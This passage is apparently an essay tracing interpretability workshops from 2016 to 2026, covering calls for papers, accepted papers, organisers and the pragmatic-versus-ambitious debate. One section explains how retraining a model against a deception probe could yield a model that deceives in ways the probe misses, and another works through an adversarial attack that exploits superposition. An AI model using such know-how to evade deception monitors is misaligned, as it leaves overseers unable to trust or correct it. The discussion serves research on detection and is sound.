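Gao agrees with Nanda that progress must be measurable but proposes different measures. To test whether people understand a feature, researchers can write an explanation of when it is active, use that to simulate its activations, substitute these for the real ones and see whether the model performs worse. For circuits, they can disrupt everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. Gao admits that all existing techniques score exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees plenty of room for improvement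 in this result, though a pragmatist could take it as a reason to work on something else.

His main evidence of progress is OpenAI's research on circuit sparsity, in which researchers train small models from scratch so that each behaviour depends on few connections. He contrasts the resulting circuits with the 2022 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, which has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the ordinary neurons. The new circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often fully understand one in a day.

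The new circuits also pass a somewhat harder test. Researchers usually check a circuit by replacing every component outside it with that component's average value. Older work averaged over sentences from the same task. But every sentence in the names task ends just before a name, so the averages may still contain the information that a name comes next, and the circuit then gets help from components it supposedly doesn't need. Gao and colleagues average over the model's whole range of training text, which removes most of this help.

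Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2022 researchers studied an existing model, while OpenAI built models that were easier to interpret. He guesses that the approach will extend to existing models. Even in OpenAI's sparse models, a randomly chosen neuron is much harder to understand than the neurons in the published circuits. He next aims to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, though that would still be very far from the models people worry about.

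### What remains in dispute

One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The reader argued that even a perfect answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that would make the answer wrong. The reader also asked why the work should not be called pragmatic if a well-supported but imperfect answer is good enough.

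The best answer in the discussion is that a detector can become unreliable when developers act on its results. Suppose a probe detects deception and a company retrains the model until the probe no longer detects it. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way that the probe misses. Choosing between several models by their probe scores also favours models that hide deception well, though the effect is slower. Someone who understood where the deception came from could try to correct the cause. This is a good reason to want more than a detector, but it depends on ambitious methods working on large models, and nobody in the exchange could cite a case of this.

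One commenter on the pragmatic announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, since "most people pivot quietly", but thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

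*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from 2026, argues more specifically that if researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats methods that ignore a model's internals, they will end up pursuing the score and neglecting understanding. It advises them to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

That choice seems too stark, because the hidden-goal experiment has a measurable result and no one can succeed at it without learning something about the model. The complaint is fairer for the detection tests. A linear probe that almost always scores harmful requests above harmless ones is extremely useful, but its users learn very little from it about how the model represents harm.

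The sparse autoencoder results support a narrower conclusion than either side's title suggests. They are a good reason to compare new methods with simple ones early on, but they don't show that complete explanations are impossible, since a poor tool for finding concepts can fail even when there are clear concepts to find. How much effort to put into the ambitious approach depends largely on how soon dangerous models will arrive. Nanda's team particularly values work that could prove useful within two to five years, whereas a commenter who defended Gao thought a research agenda was promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

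### The San Diego workshop

The second workshop ran from 8 am to 5 pm on 7 December 2025. It accepted papers of up to four or nine pages and had two poster sessions. According to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), the keynote speakers were Chris Olah of Anthropic, Been Kim of Google DeepMind and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the AI research organisation Transluce.

Olah again spoke remotely, in a talk called *Reflections on Interpretability* (Olah, 2025). Kim, who had organised the first WHI nine years earlier, covered 15 years of research in 15 minutes in *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability* (Kim, 2025). A Pareto frontier is the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Schwettmann's talk was *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (Schwettmann, 2025).

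An attendee's notes, *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), describe three of the papers, which together illustrate both approaches. One paper uses superposition to explain adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. Features in superposition share a network's dimensions, so they can interfere with one another.

A made-up network with two dimensions shows how this could work. It represents "stop sign" as (1, 0), "grass" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "brick" as (−0.5, −0.87). A picture of a stop sign produces the activation (1, 0), and later layers use the first number as the strength of the stop sign. An attacker then adds grass and brick textures at full strength. The activation becomes (1 − 0.5 − 0.5, 0 + 0.87 − 0.87) = (0, 0), so the later layers no longer detect the sign, even though the attacker left it unchanged. If the network had a separate dimension for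 each feature, the value for the sign would still be 1.

A person would easily notice textures this strong, but a real network has many more features to exploit. If 100 of them each have a cosine of −0.05 with the sign's direction, adding just 0.1 of each lowers the reading by 0.5.

The paper uses interference to explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. The explanation makes sense if the two networks arrange their features similarly. Another of the papers gives a reason to expect that they do. It finds that correlations in the training data shape the arrangement and can produce ordered circles and clusters of related meanings like those in language models. Both papers start with how networks represent things, as ambitious researchers would like, and the explanation of attacks also bears on a practical problem.

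The third paper is closer to the pragmatic approach. It presents ContextBench, a benchmark for methods that generate fluent text to activate a chosen feature or trigger a chosen behaviour in a model. An auditor could use such a method to search for ordinary-looking prompts that make a model misbehave, and developers can try to improve their scores on the benchmark.

### Seoul and the 2026 NeurIPS programme

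The organisers of the third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held in Seoul in July 2026, made the dispute part of the programme. In their ICML abstract, they said they had designed the workshop to foster debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches and to present emerging methods. Researchers had until 8 May to submit. The workshop also welcomed papers already accepted for ICML's main conference, which gave researchers a chance to show finished work to specialists.

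The next NeurIPS workshops take place from 11 to 13 December 2026, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. Acceptance rates for proposals ranged from 21.5% for Sydney to 25.4% for Paris. NeurIPS also introduced a limit of eight organisers per workshop, fewer than the twelve it listed for the 2025 mechanistic workshop.

Four of the workshops have interpretability, explanation or attribution as their main subject: Interpretability as a Science, Interpretability for Discovery, XAI4Science and the third edition of Attributing Model Behavior at Scale. None has "mechanistic" in its title. The mechanistic series has met once a year and had already held its 2026 meeting in Seoul, so its absence here isn't a sign of decline.

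Three of the four titles mention science or discovery. ICML hosted a workshop on using interpretability for science in 2020, before the mechanistic series began.

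## The reasons given in calls for papers, 2016–2026

Calls for papers, workshop websites and the abstracts in the ICML and NeurIPS programmes give a fuller account than workshop titles of what organisers thought interpretability was for. This section compares ten workshops, including three editions of WHI, all three mechanistic workshops and some of the events between them.

The organisers' reasons fall into seven groups, which are easiest to explain with the hospital that wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days:

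- Trust and adoption: doctors won't use the model unless they can see why it gives a patient a high score.
- Law and fairness: the hospital has to answer to a regulator, or wants to check for discrimination.
- Science: researchers want to learn something from the model, either about the world (why patients come back) or about how neural networks work.
- Debugging: developers want to find and fix the model's faults.
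- Operational safety: a wrong prediction could harm a patient, so the predictions have to be reliable.
- Alignment safety: the hospital's next system might pursue unintended aims or deceive the people overseeing it.
- Control: engineers want to change what a model does, for example by altering its activations.

In the table, "yes" means the organisers gave this as a reason for the work, and "topic" means they only listed it as a subject for papers. The science column shows which kind of science they meant. The categories and coding are original to this comparison, and another reader might fill in several cells differently.

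| Workshop | Trust | Law and fairness | Science | Debugging | Operational safety | Alignment safety | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI, 2016 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| WHI, 2017 | yes | – | – | topic | yes | – | – |
| NIPS symposium, 2017 | – | unclear | world | yes | yes | unclear | – |
| WHI, 2020 | topic | topic | – | topic | – | – | – |
| Explainable AI, ICML 2021 | unclear | – | networks | – | yes | – | – |
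| Mechanistic, ICML 2024 | – | – | networks | yes | yes | unclear | topic |
| MINT, NeurIPS 2024 | – | yes | – | – | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Actionable, ICML 2025 | – | topic | – | topic | topic | – | unclear |
| Mechanistic, NeurIPS 2025 | – | – | networks | – | unclear | yes | – |
| Mechanistic, ICML 2026 | – | – | networks | – | unclear | yes | – |

The unclear cells come from these phrases:

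| Workshop | Wording | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS symposium, 2017 | "safe AI" | It is one item in a long list and could mean either kind of safety |
| NIPS symposium, 2017 | "AI ethics" | It probably includes fairness, but the organisers gave no example |
| Explainable AI, ICML 2021 | "correctness and trustworthiness of an explanation result" | An explanation can deserve trust without making anyone trust the model |
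| Mechanistic, ICML 2024 | "undesirable behavior" | It could be an ordinary mistake or the pursuit of an unintended aim |
| MINT, NeurIPS 2024 | "harmful and toxic content" | An insulting answer is neither a misread scan nor a deception |
| Actionable, ICML 2025 | "alternative techniques like fine-tuning, prompting" | People use these to control a model, but also to make it more accurate |
| Mechanistic, 2025 and 2026 | "ensure reliability" | The organisers named no use, such as medicine or driving |

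### WHI's repeated sentence

In ICML's 2016 programme, the WHI organisers wrote that it was "a very exciting time" to study interpretable machine learning, because the advances behind black-box models were "now also starting" to help researchers build interpretable ones. They didn't mention anyone who needed an interpretable model. On the same page, only the organisers of a separate workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, connected reliability with high-stakes uses and long-run benefit.

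The same sentence appeared in 2017 and again in 2020, without the original's "(e.g., deep learning)". In 2020, four years after the original, the wording was still that the advances were "now also starting" to help.

The organisers added a practical argument in 2017. In ICML's text, they wanted predictions to be "adopted, trusted, and safely used by decision makers", who included doctors, judges, and executives deciding whether to enter a market or buy a company. Medical treatments and prison sentences are clear cases of operational safety, but buying a company isn't, so "safely" may have meant little more than "without nasty surprises". The paragraph's main argument is about adoption, since a black box that nobody dares to use has no effect.

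ICML's 2020 abstract for WHI leaves out the doctors and judges and instead describes interpretability as a bridge between machine learning and research on reasoning and planning. Someone who compared only the programmes would conclude that WHI had barely changed since 2016 and had dropped its best argument.

The full call that the organisers mailed to researchers in 2020 for the ICML workshop doesn't contain the "exciting time" sentence, and it includes that year's special focus on practice. It lists all ten topics from 2017 in nearly the same words, plus three new ones: experiences of deploying interpretability at scale, "transparent models for auditability", and interdisciplinary work on transparency. The organisers therefore reused WHI's 2016 wording almost unchanged in the short abstract, but not in the full call. They still didn't mention safety in either text.

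They didn't mention science either, perhaps because another workshop that day was devoted to it. The organisers of ICML's workshop on scientific discovery pointed out that models can predict risk factors for heart disease from images of the retina, and hoped that learning which features matter would give scientists new insights.

### Safe AI as one topic among nine

Unlike WHI's organisers, the 2017 NIPS symposium's organisers gave a long list of reasons. They wrote in their abstract that interpreting what models learn had "profound implications" for explainable machine learning, causality, safe AI, social science, automatic scientific discovery, human-computer interaction, crowdsourcing, machine teaching and AI ethics. The call for papers that Andrew Gordon Wilson circulated listed "Safe AI and AI Ethics" as a single topic.

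This is too little to tell whether the organisers were thinking of advanced systems with unintended aims. Their only example of safety is finding a self-driving car's rare but serious mistakes.

The NIPS abstract discusses crime prediction at greater length. The organisers argued that by interpreting a model that predicts crime well, researchers may learn what drives crime and help governments design better policies. They may also discover how clusters of crimes affect later ones and use this to build a more accurate model. The organisers presented the example only as a source of scientific and practical insight, without warning about discrimination, which the dispute over COMPAS had already raised.

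The organisers of ICML's 2021 explainable AI workshop, *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI*, were less optimistic. The open problems they listed in ICML's programme were mostly about missing theory. On the workshop's website, they complained that researchers still lacked the principles behind deep networks' success and their resilience to adversarial attacks. They called the study of networks' internal mechanisms a "compelling yet controversial topic". They treated understanding networks as a goal in itself, alongside the hoped-for uses in medicine, finance and driving, three years before the first mechanistic workshop.

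XAI in Action is another workshop that could represent these years. Its organisers wanted to know what was holding back explainable AI in each use, and so assumed that the uses were worthwhile.

### What changed in the calls after 2023

None of the five calls from 2024 onwards gives trust among doctors or judges as a reason for interpretability. The closest is the official call for the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, whose organisers wrote that not knowing how models work can make it difficult to "rely on these models in high-stakes situations". WHI organisers could have given the same reason. But the sentence also mentions the difficulty of dealing with models that behave undesirably, which is a different worry because the model itself may be the source of trouble.

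Some of the topics the organisers suggested in that call are familiar from alignment research, though they didn't use the words "safety" or "alignment". They asked whether interpretability could help prevent jailbreaks or reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a mild example of an unintended aim, since developers want a helpful model and may get one that seeks approval. The organisers also suggested studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They listed many questions about networks for their own sake too, such as whether different networks learn the same features and what biological and artificial circuits have in common.

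The organisers of MINT, the NeurIPS workshop on *Foundation Model Interventions*, were mainly interested in control. In the programme text, they worried that models would produce undesirable content, perpetuate biases and promote harmful behaviour, and proposed intervening on activations or weights to get "fine-grained control". They also mentioned misuse, where a person causes harm with a model that follows instructions. This kind of safety fits neither of the two meanings of safety well. A company can want a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers without expecting it to choose a patient's treatment or deceive anyone. The call for papers omits these worries and starts with the technical topics.

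For the 2025 Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, the organisers returned to some older concerns and asked for work on hallucinations, biases and attacks, and on "high-stakes, less-explored domains like healthcare, finance, and cybersecurity". Healthcare was already a familiar topic at the first WHI, so calling it less explored shows how far the subject had moved towards language models.

The clearest statement of an alignment concern came later that year, on the website of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025. The workshop gave three practical reasons for closing the gap between models' performance and people's understanding of them: to predict behaviour, to ensure reliability, and to "detect sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior". It also called understanding the mechanisms behind networks' decisions a "fundamental scientific challenge" and warned that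 the deepest mysteries of machine learning may stay out of reach.

The organisers reused the paragraph word for word on the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's website for ICML 2026, so the last two entries in the alignment column come from the same text. In ICML's 2026 abstract, they paired safety with science again in new words, writing that the lack of understanding "causes significant issues for safety and scientific understanding". They did not rank the two in either edition.

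The older argument about doctors and lenders still appeared at the conferences in 2025. The organisers of a NeurIPS workshop on constrained optimisation wrote that year that credit scoring, medical diagnosis and autonomous systems create a growing demand for fairness, safety, robustness and interpretability. They proposed building these requirements into training as explicit constraints. Their concerns were closer to WHI's in 2017 than were those of the mechanistic workshop held at the same time.

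### One workshop, different readers

The Alignment Forum is an obvious place to look for motives that organisers left out of their official texts, because most of its readers care about risks from advanced AI. One might expect the 2024 organisers to have written about deceptive models there, and about high-stakes uses and basic science when writing for ICML.

Nanda gives no safety reason in his forum post announcing the workshop. He presents it as a sign that the field was gaining academic legitimacy and as a good chance for "field building" and sharing recent progress. He invites any work that brings people closer to a principled understanding of what goes on inside models, but doesn't explain why that understanding is worth having. The official call comes closer to a safety reason, since it mentions jailbreaks and undesirable behaviour.

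The most likely explanation is that the forum's readers didn't need persuading. Many already thought mechanistic research would help with alignment but had less reason to care about an academic workshop, so Nanda explained why the workshop mattered. A researcher who found the call through ICML would have known what a workshop was but might have needed a reason to look inside a network. If this is right, organisers may say least about a motive where it is most widely shared. But this is only one short post, and Nanda may just have wanted to keep it brief.

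The wording for later editions also depended on where it appeared. In its July 2025 newsletter, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop said that papers should improve people's ability to understand networks through their internal states, and did not mention deception. The official NeurIPS programme listed the organisers but included no abstract, so the paragraph about deceptive behaviour appeared only on the website. In its 2026 newsletter, the workshop likewise asked for methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory without giving a reason for any of them. If the table were based only on the newsletters, the alignment column would have no "yes" in it.

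### Why organisers' reasons may not be their motives

Workshop organisers first have to persuade a conference to accept their proposal. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, 2025) told them to list the problems they wanted to see solved and explain why these were important and how the workshop would help. Reviewers would consider whether the community would find the topic "interesting, exciting and useful", and what made the workshop "enticingly different from the hundreds" before it. Under these rules, even someone who studies networks out of curiosity has to name an important problem, and safety is an easy one to choose.

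The ICML 2026 abstract looks like part of such a proposal. It begins with "We propose", mentions the success of the previous editions, and argues that the subject is relevant to anyone who has trained a network. The debate it describes between pragmatic and ambitious researchers was real, and it also gave the third edition something new to offer.

Once their event is accepted, organisers need papers, so they have a reason to list many topics. The symposium's nine fields may reflect whom the organisers hoped to attract more than what they cared about. Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues complained that many proposals were too broad and saw "a tendency to overreach for the sake of going big".

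Calls can also understate a motive. The organisers of the second actionability workshop co-wrote a position paper with Orgad and colleagues. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", but the 2025 call doesn't mention alignment. The organisers do ask for improvements in "model alignment" on the website for COLM's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), but they hadn't necessarily changed their minds, because that text is a statement of purpose and the 2025 text is a list of topics.

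*Is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), by the attendee who works on additive models, describes how people at the first actionability workshop differed in their own reasons for studying interpretability. Many of the newer researchers had come to it through mechanistic work and the alignment problem, while others had older goals, such as helping a doctor find a pattern like the asthma one. The attendee was in the second group but admitted that, when working on theory, they often didn't care about practical use at all.

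Been Kim gave the opening talk at that workshop and offered a way to describe the difference. She had helped organise WHI from its first edition to its last. In the attendee's account, she said interpretability means helping people understand things that a machine has learned and they don't know, such as by teaching chess players AlphaZero's concepts. She used "controllability" for the opposite task of bringing a machine's representations closer to human understanding, and the attendee placed alignment in that category. By this definition, much of what MINT's organisers wanted wasn't interpretability, even though they hoped to achieve it by understanding how models work.

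The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly reports that safety motivates many mechanistic studies, but it also defends the work as a way "to learn from a model, not just to audit and control it". It compares the curiosity behind such research to the wish to understand activity in the human brain. Either motive could lead a researcher to study how a network adds numbers, and the researcher could have submitted the paper to any of the three mechanistic workshops without stating a motive.

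## Who took part and which papers were accepted, 2016–2026

The accepted papers are a better guide than the calls to what people worked on, because the organisers wrote the calls but other researchers wrote most of the papers. The counts below use the full lists from five meetings: the first WHI, the 2017 NIPS symposium, the third WHI in 2018, MINT at NeurIPS 2024 and the first Workshop on Actionable Interpretability at ICML 2025. The actionability workshop's website lists 82 different papers, one of them twice under slightly different titles, while ICML's programme lists 89 posters. The counts leave out the mechanistic workshops, but a few of their papers serve as examples.

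### Papers by kind

Each paper counts once. The coding was devised for this comparison and is based on each paper's title and any subject tags printed beside it. Papers already discussed, such as Lipton's, are coded by their contents instead.

- An inherently interpretable model is one whose title describes a readable form, such as "Learning Interpretable Musical Compositional Rules and Traces", or a way of making the model itself easier to read.
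- Post-hoc explanation covers methods for explaining a finished model's outputs, such as "Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection", and evaluations of those methods.
- A study of internals has a title that refers to activations, neurons, attention, learned representations or tools for working with them. It counts whether the researchers wanted to understand these things or change them.
- A user study measures how people respond to a model or an explanation.
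- A position or legal paper mainly presents an argument.

Titles that fit none of these, or could fit several, are in the last column.

| Meeting | Papers | Inherently interpretable | Post-hoc | Internals | User study | Position or legal | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI, 2016 | 24 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| NIPS symposium, 2017 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| WHI, 2018 | 17 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
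| MINT, 2024 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Actionable, 2025 | 82 | 6 | 10 | 41 | 1 | 0 | 24 |

Studies of model internals made up 3 of the 66 early papers and half of the 82 papers at the 2025 actionability workshop. The share at MINT was even higher, but its organisers had asked for work on interventions, so the actionability workshop is the fairer comparison with the early papers.

Inherently interpretable models were already losing ground by 2018. *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* lists only two papers that clearly present one, "Deep Neural Decision Trees" and a paper on learning diverse rules. Lists this short can vary a lot by chance, but the decline fits the rest of that year's programme, in which researchers proposed and tested post-hoc explanations.

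Only two of the 181 papers are clearly user studies, although Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for such experiments in 2017. Position papers appear only in the earlier lists, but some later papers may be position papers whose titles don't show it.

Some papers are hard to classify by kind. One in *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* compares which parts of a picture people and deep networks look at when they answer a question about it. It counts here as a study of internals because a network's attention is part of its internal workings. It could also be called a user study because it involves measurements of people, but none of them receives an explanation or has to rely on a model. It is the only study of internals counted for 2016, so a reader who classified it differently would count none.

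### Papers by model

The next table shows the kind of model each paper studied. The language-model column includes only papers whose titles name a language model or a transformer. Papers on models that handle both images and text are under image models, which lowers the language-model figures.

| Meeting | Rules, trees, linear models or formulas | Image models | Recurrent networks | Language models or transformers | Any, other or unstated |
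|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI, 2016 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| NIPS symposium, 2017 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| WHI, 2018 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| MINT, 2024 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Actionable, 2025 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 28 | 41 |

The zeros for language models up to 2018 are expected, because researchers first described the transformer in 2017. It is more surprising that rules and trees have zeros in 2024 and 2025, though a few papers in the last column may use them without saying so in the title.

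The figure of 28 for 2025 is certainly too low, because it leaves out papers about language models that don't have the words "language model" in their titles. "Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns", for example, is about the word "wait" in a language model's written reasoning. About a dozen of the other papers left out are very probably about language models too, and counting them would bring the share to nearly half.

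*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper from the 2024 mechanistic workshop, shows how the columns can overlap. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted existing circuit-finding methods to Mamba, a recurrent language model. They looked for the circuit that completes a sentence with the right name and found evidence that layer 39 is a bottleneck, where the model shifts the names one position forward and stores them linearly.

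Mamba is similar in architecture to the recurrent networks of 2016 to 2018, one of which processed electrocardiograms, but it is used in the same way as GPT-2. It would count as a language model under the rule above, because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso wanted to know whether methods developed for current language models would still work on future ones.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* presents the reverse problem. It studies models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. These would also count as language models, although their training data contained no sentences and their features represent facts such as "there is a knight on F3".

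### Who employed the organisers

The programmes for the 2017 symposium and the 2020 WHI list the organisers' names but not their employers, so these two events are harder to compare than the first WHI and the first two mechanistic workshops.

| Workshop | Organisers | University | Company | Safety organisation | Other or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI, 2016 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mechanistic, ICML 2024 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
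| Mechanistic, NeurIPS 2025 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The two company employees in 2016 worked at IBM, and Been Kim was at the Allen Institute, a nonprofit. The figures for 2024 come from the workshop's website (ICML, 2024), and those for 2025 come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's site. The 2025 site lists two organisers who are not on the official NeurIPS list and omits Sarah Wiegreffe, who is on it.

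Several people had two employers, and the table counts each person under the first one listed. For example, Martin Wattenberg was a Harvard professor and a Google DeepMind researcher, and moving him to the company column would change the 2025 figures to five and three.

The three from safety organisations in 2025 were Stefan Heimersheim of FAR.AI, Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Matthew Wearden of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The rise from zero to three overstates the change, because Chan had also helped organise the 2024 workshop as a doctoral student at Berkeley and had only changed employer. An employer is also a rough guide to someone's concerns. Chan had worked on the grokking paper, which was concerned with warning signs of new abilities, when he would have counted in the table as a university researcher.

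Safety organisations were not new to ICML's workshops either. Two of the six organisers of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, held on the same day as the first WHI, worked at MIRI. Safety organisations thus supplied a larger share of its organisers than at the 2025 mechanistic workshop, though the group was smaller. By 2025, people from these organisations were helping to run the interpretability workshop itself.

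### People who link the two periods

Eight people organised WHI in 2016, 2018 or 2020, not counting the merged event of 2019. Only Kim was also an organiser, speaker or panellist at the mechanistic workshops of 2024 and 2025. In 2025 she spoke at both the mechanistic workshop and the actionability workshop. Her talk at the actionability workshop, *Agentic Interpretability and Neologism*, was about what language models can offer people (Kim, 2025).

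Wattenberg is the other clear link. He spoke at WHI in 2018 and helped organise the mechanistic workshop in 2025. That year he also co-wrote a poster for the actionability workshop on how a chatbot represents its user. Fernanda Viégas, another co-author, had given a talk on dashboards for AI systems at NeurIPS's MINT workshop, under the heading "A User-Centered Approach to Interpretability". Some concern for users therefore continued after the move to studying activations.

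At least five others took part in both periods, if workshops on debugging and reliability count:

| Person | By 2020 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Julius Adebayo | Organised the debugging workshop at ICLR | Organised the mechanistic workshop, 2025 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Organised the reliability and debugging workshops | Spoke at MINT |
| Himabindu Lakkaraju | Organised the debugging workshop | Organised Interpretable AI, NeurIPS 2024 |
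| Rich Caruana | Organised the 2017 symposium and the debugging workshop | Paper at Interpretable AI |
| Cynthia Rudin | Gave an opinion piece at the debugging workshop | Paper at Interpretable AI |

All five were involved in the small ICLR workshop on debugging in 2019, and four of them were among its six organisers. That workshop seems to have had stronger personal links to the later period than WHI did, probably because debugging suits people with different aims. A doctor's adviser and an alignment researcher both need to find a model's faults.

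Caruana, Rudin and Lakkaraju appear at Interpretable AI, the workshop that set out to connect classical and modern research, but not at the mechanistic workshops. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, gave an invited talk at Interpretable AI, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), about how well the method had worked and its biggest problems. The topic suited an audience that had argued for years about whether explanations could be trusted.

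The workshops on language-model interpretability had closer ties to the newer ICML events than WHI did. *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Najoung Kim and colleagues, 2024) had six editors, and three of them (Yonatan Belinkov, Hosein Mohebbi and Aaron Mueller) co-wrote posters for the actionability workshop the next summer. None of WHI's eight organisers co-wrote one.

The newer workshops also had many people in common. Five of the seven organisers of the 2024 mechanistic workshop returned in 2025. Two of those five, Nanda and Atticus Geiger, each co-wrote three of the actionability posters. ICML's schedule for the actionability workshop lists talks by Kim and Sarah Schwettmann, two of the three keynote speakers in San Diego that December. Because a few dozen well-connected people could have a large effect on all these events, the papers and talks are not independent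 signs of what the whole field thought.

### How many people came

The NeurIPS 2025 mechanistic workshop attracted over 600 people, according to the proposal for the third edition, which ICML published. This is the best attendance figure for a mechanistic workshop. The 2018 NeurIPS workshop on audio, speech and language drew over 300 people. No count has been published for any of the WHIs, the 2017 symposium, MINT, the actionability workshop or the first mechanistic workshop in Vienna.

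This makes it impossible to say how much the audience grew, but the number of accepted papers is a partial substitute. WHI accepted 24 papers in 2016 and 17 in 2018. The Vienna workshop accepted 93 of more than 140 submissions, over five times as many papers as WHI accepted in 2018.

The number of accepted papers and the number of attendees don't necessarily grow together. Organisers can accept more posters because the room has more wall space, and a famous speaker can fill a workshop with people who have never written a paper on the subject.

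### A new purpose, or just new models?

The papers may have changed because researchers had a new purpose, such as finding deception in advanced AI instead of helping doctors check a prediction, or because interpretability researchers followed the rest of machine learning to language models. These two explanations are easy to confuse.

The general shift toward foundation models was large. In 2026, Neu and Paquette wrote that it was "no surprise" that many of ICML's workshop proposals were about generative AI and large language models. Seven of 20 other workshop abstracts in ICML's 2024 programme mention foundation models.

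In 2025, 28 of 82 papers at the actionability workshop (34%) had a language model or transformer in their titles. The same was true of five of 23 other workshops (22%) that NeurIPS held on the same day as the mechanistic interpretability workshop, or eight (35%) if any foundation model counts.

The comparison is rough, since a workshop's title has to cover many papers and is likely to be vaguer than the title of a single paper. But the comparison gives little reason to think that interpretability researchers were unusually keen on language models. BlackboxNLP is no use for this question, because everything there is about language.

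The general move explains the choice of models fairly well, but it less obviously explains the switch to studying internals. If researchers had changed only the models and kept their old methods, the later lists would include many more papers offering post-hoc explanations of what chatbots write.

Image models, which people studied in both periods, offer one way to separate the two. The three early lists contain 13 image papers in total, and the actionability workshop also has 13. Three of the early papers and five of the later ones are studies of internals. That difference is too small to mean much, and reclassifying two unclear papers from 2017, on the retina and on the shapes of drilled holes, would remove it. Of the 28 papers from 2025 that name a language model or transformer, 18 are studies of internals.

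The switch in methods seems to have come largely with language models, perhaps because the earlier methods don't suit them well. The most popular approach of 2016 was the short rule list, and nobody can write one that answers email. Saliency maps are also awkward for chatbots, because a 300-word answer involves hundreds of separate predictions, each with its own map.

Language researchers also continued to probe activations. "BERTology in the Modern World", accepted at the INTERPLAY workshop at COLM, applies such probes to 16 models ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1.

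The method also worked on image models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the image network that Olah's group had studied at Distill, and found curve detectors that nobody had spotted by looking at single neurons. Image researchers could also take their work to a separate workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision, so the 13 image papers from 2025 may understate how many of these researchers had adopted such methods.

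There is also some evidence of a new purpose. Five titles at the actionability workshop mention deception, lying, misalignment, reward hacking or a model's awareness of being evaluated, while no title from 2016 to 2018 does. In *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, a paper at the mechanistic workshop the year before, Golechha and Dao (2024) looked for representations of dishonesty in a chatbot and argued that the field's established methods were insufficient for this task.

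But the workshops kept accepting papers on medicine. Five of the 66 early titles are about medicine, including one on breast scans and Lipton's on what doctors will accept. At the actionability workshop, five of the 82 titles are about medicine, covering radiology, X-rays, patient monitoring, health records and the effects of treatment. The share fell only from 8% to 6%. One of these five, on a language model specialised for radiology, applies sparse autoencoders, which alignment researchers had made popular, to the sort of problem WHI's organisers had in mind.

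Titles are weak evidence of why researchers did the work, since someone may study how a model stores facts because they worry about deception or just because they find it interesting. Still, this evidence suggests that most of the change in papers would probably have happened without any concern about alignment. That concern may have had more influence on who funded the work and who organised the workshops.

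The counts probably exaggerate the decline of the older research, because none of the later lists comes from a direct successor to WHI. In 2024, researchers who still built additive models and rule lists had a better place to send their papers than MINT, because the organizers of the Interpretable AI workshop, also at NeurIPS that year, specifically requested such work.
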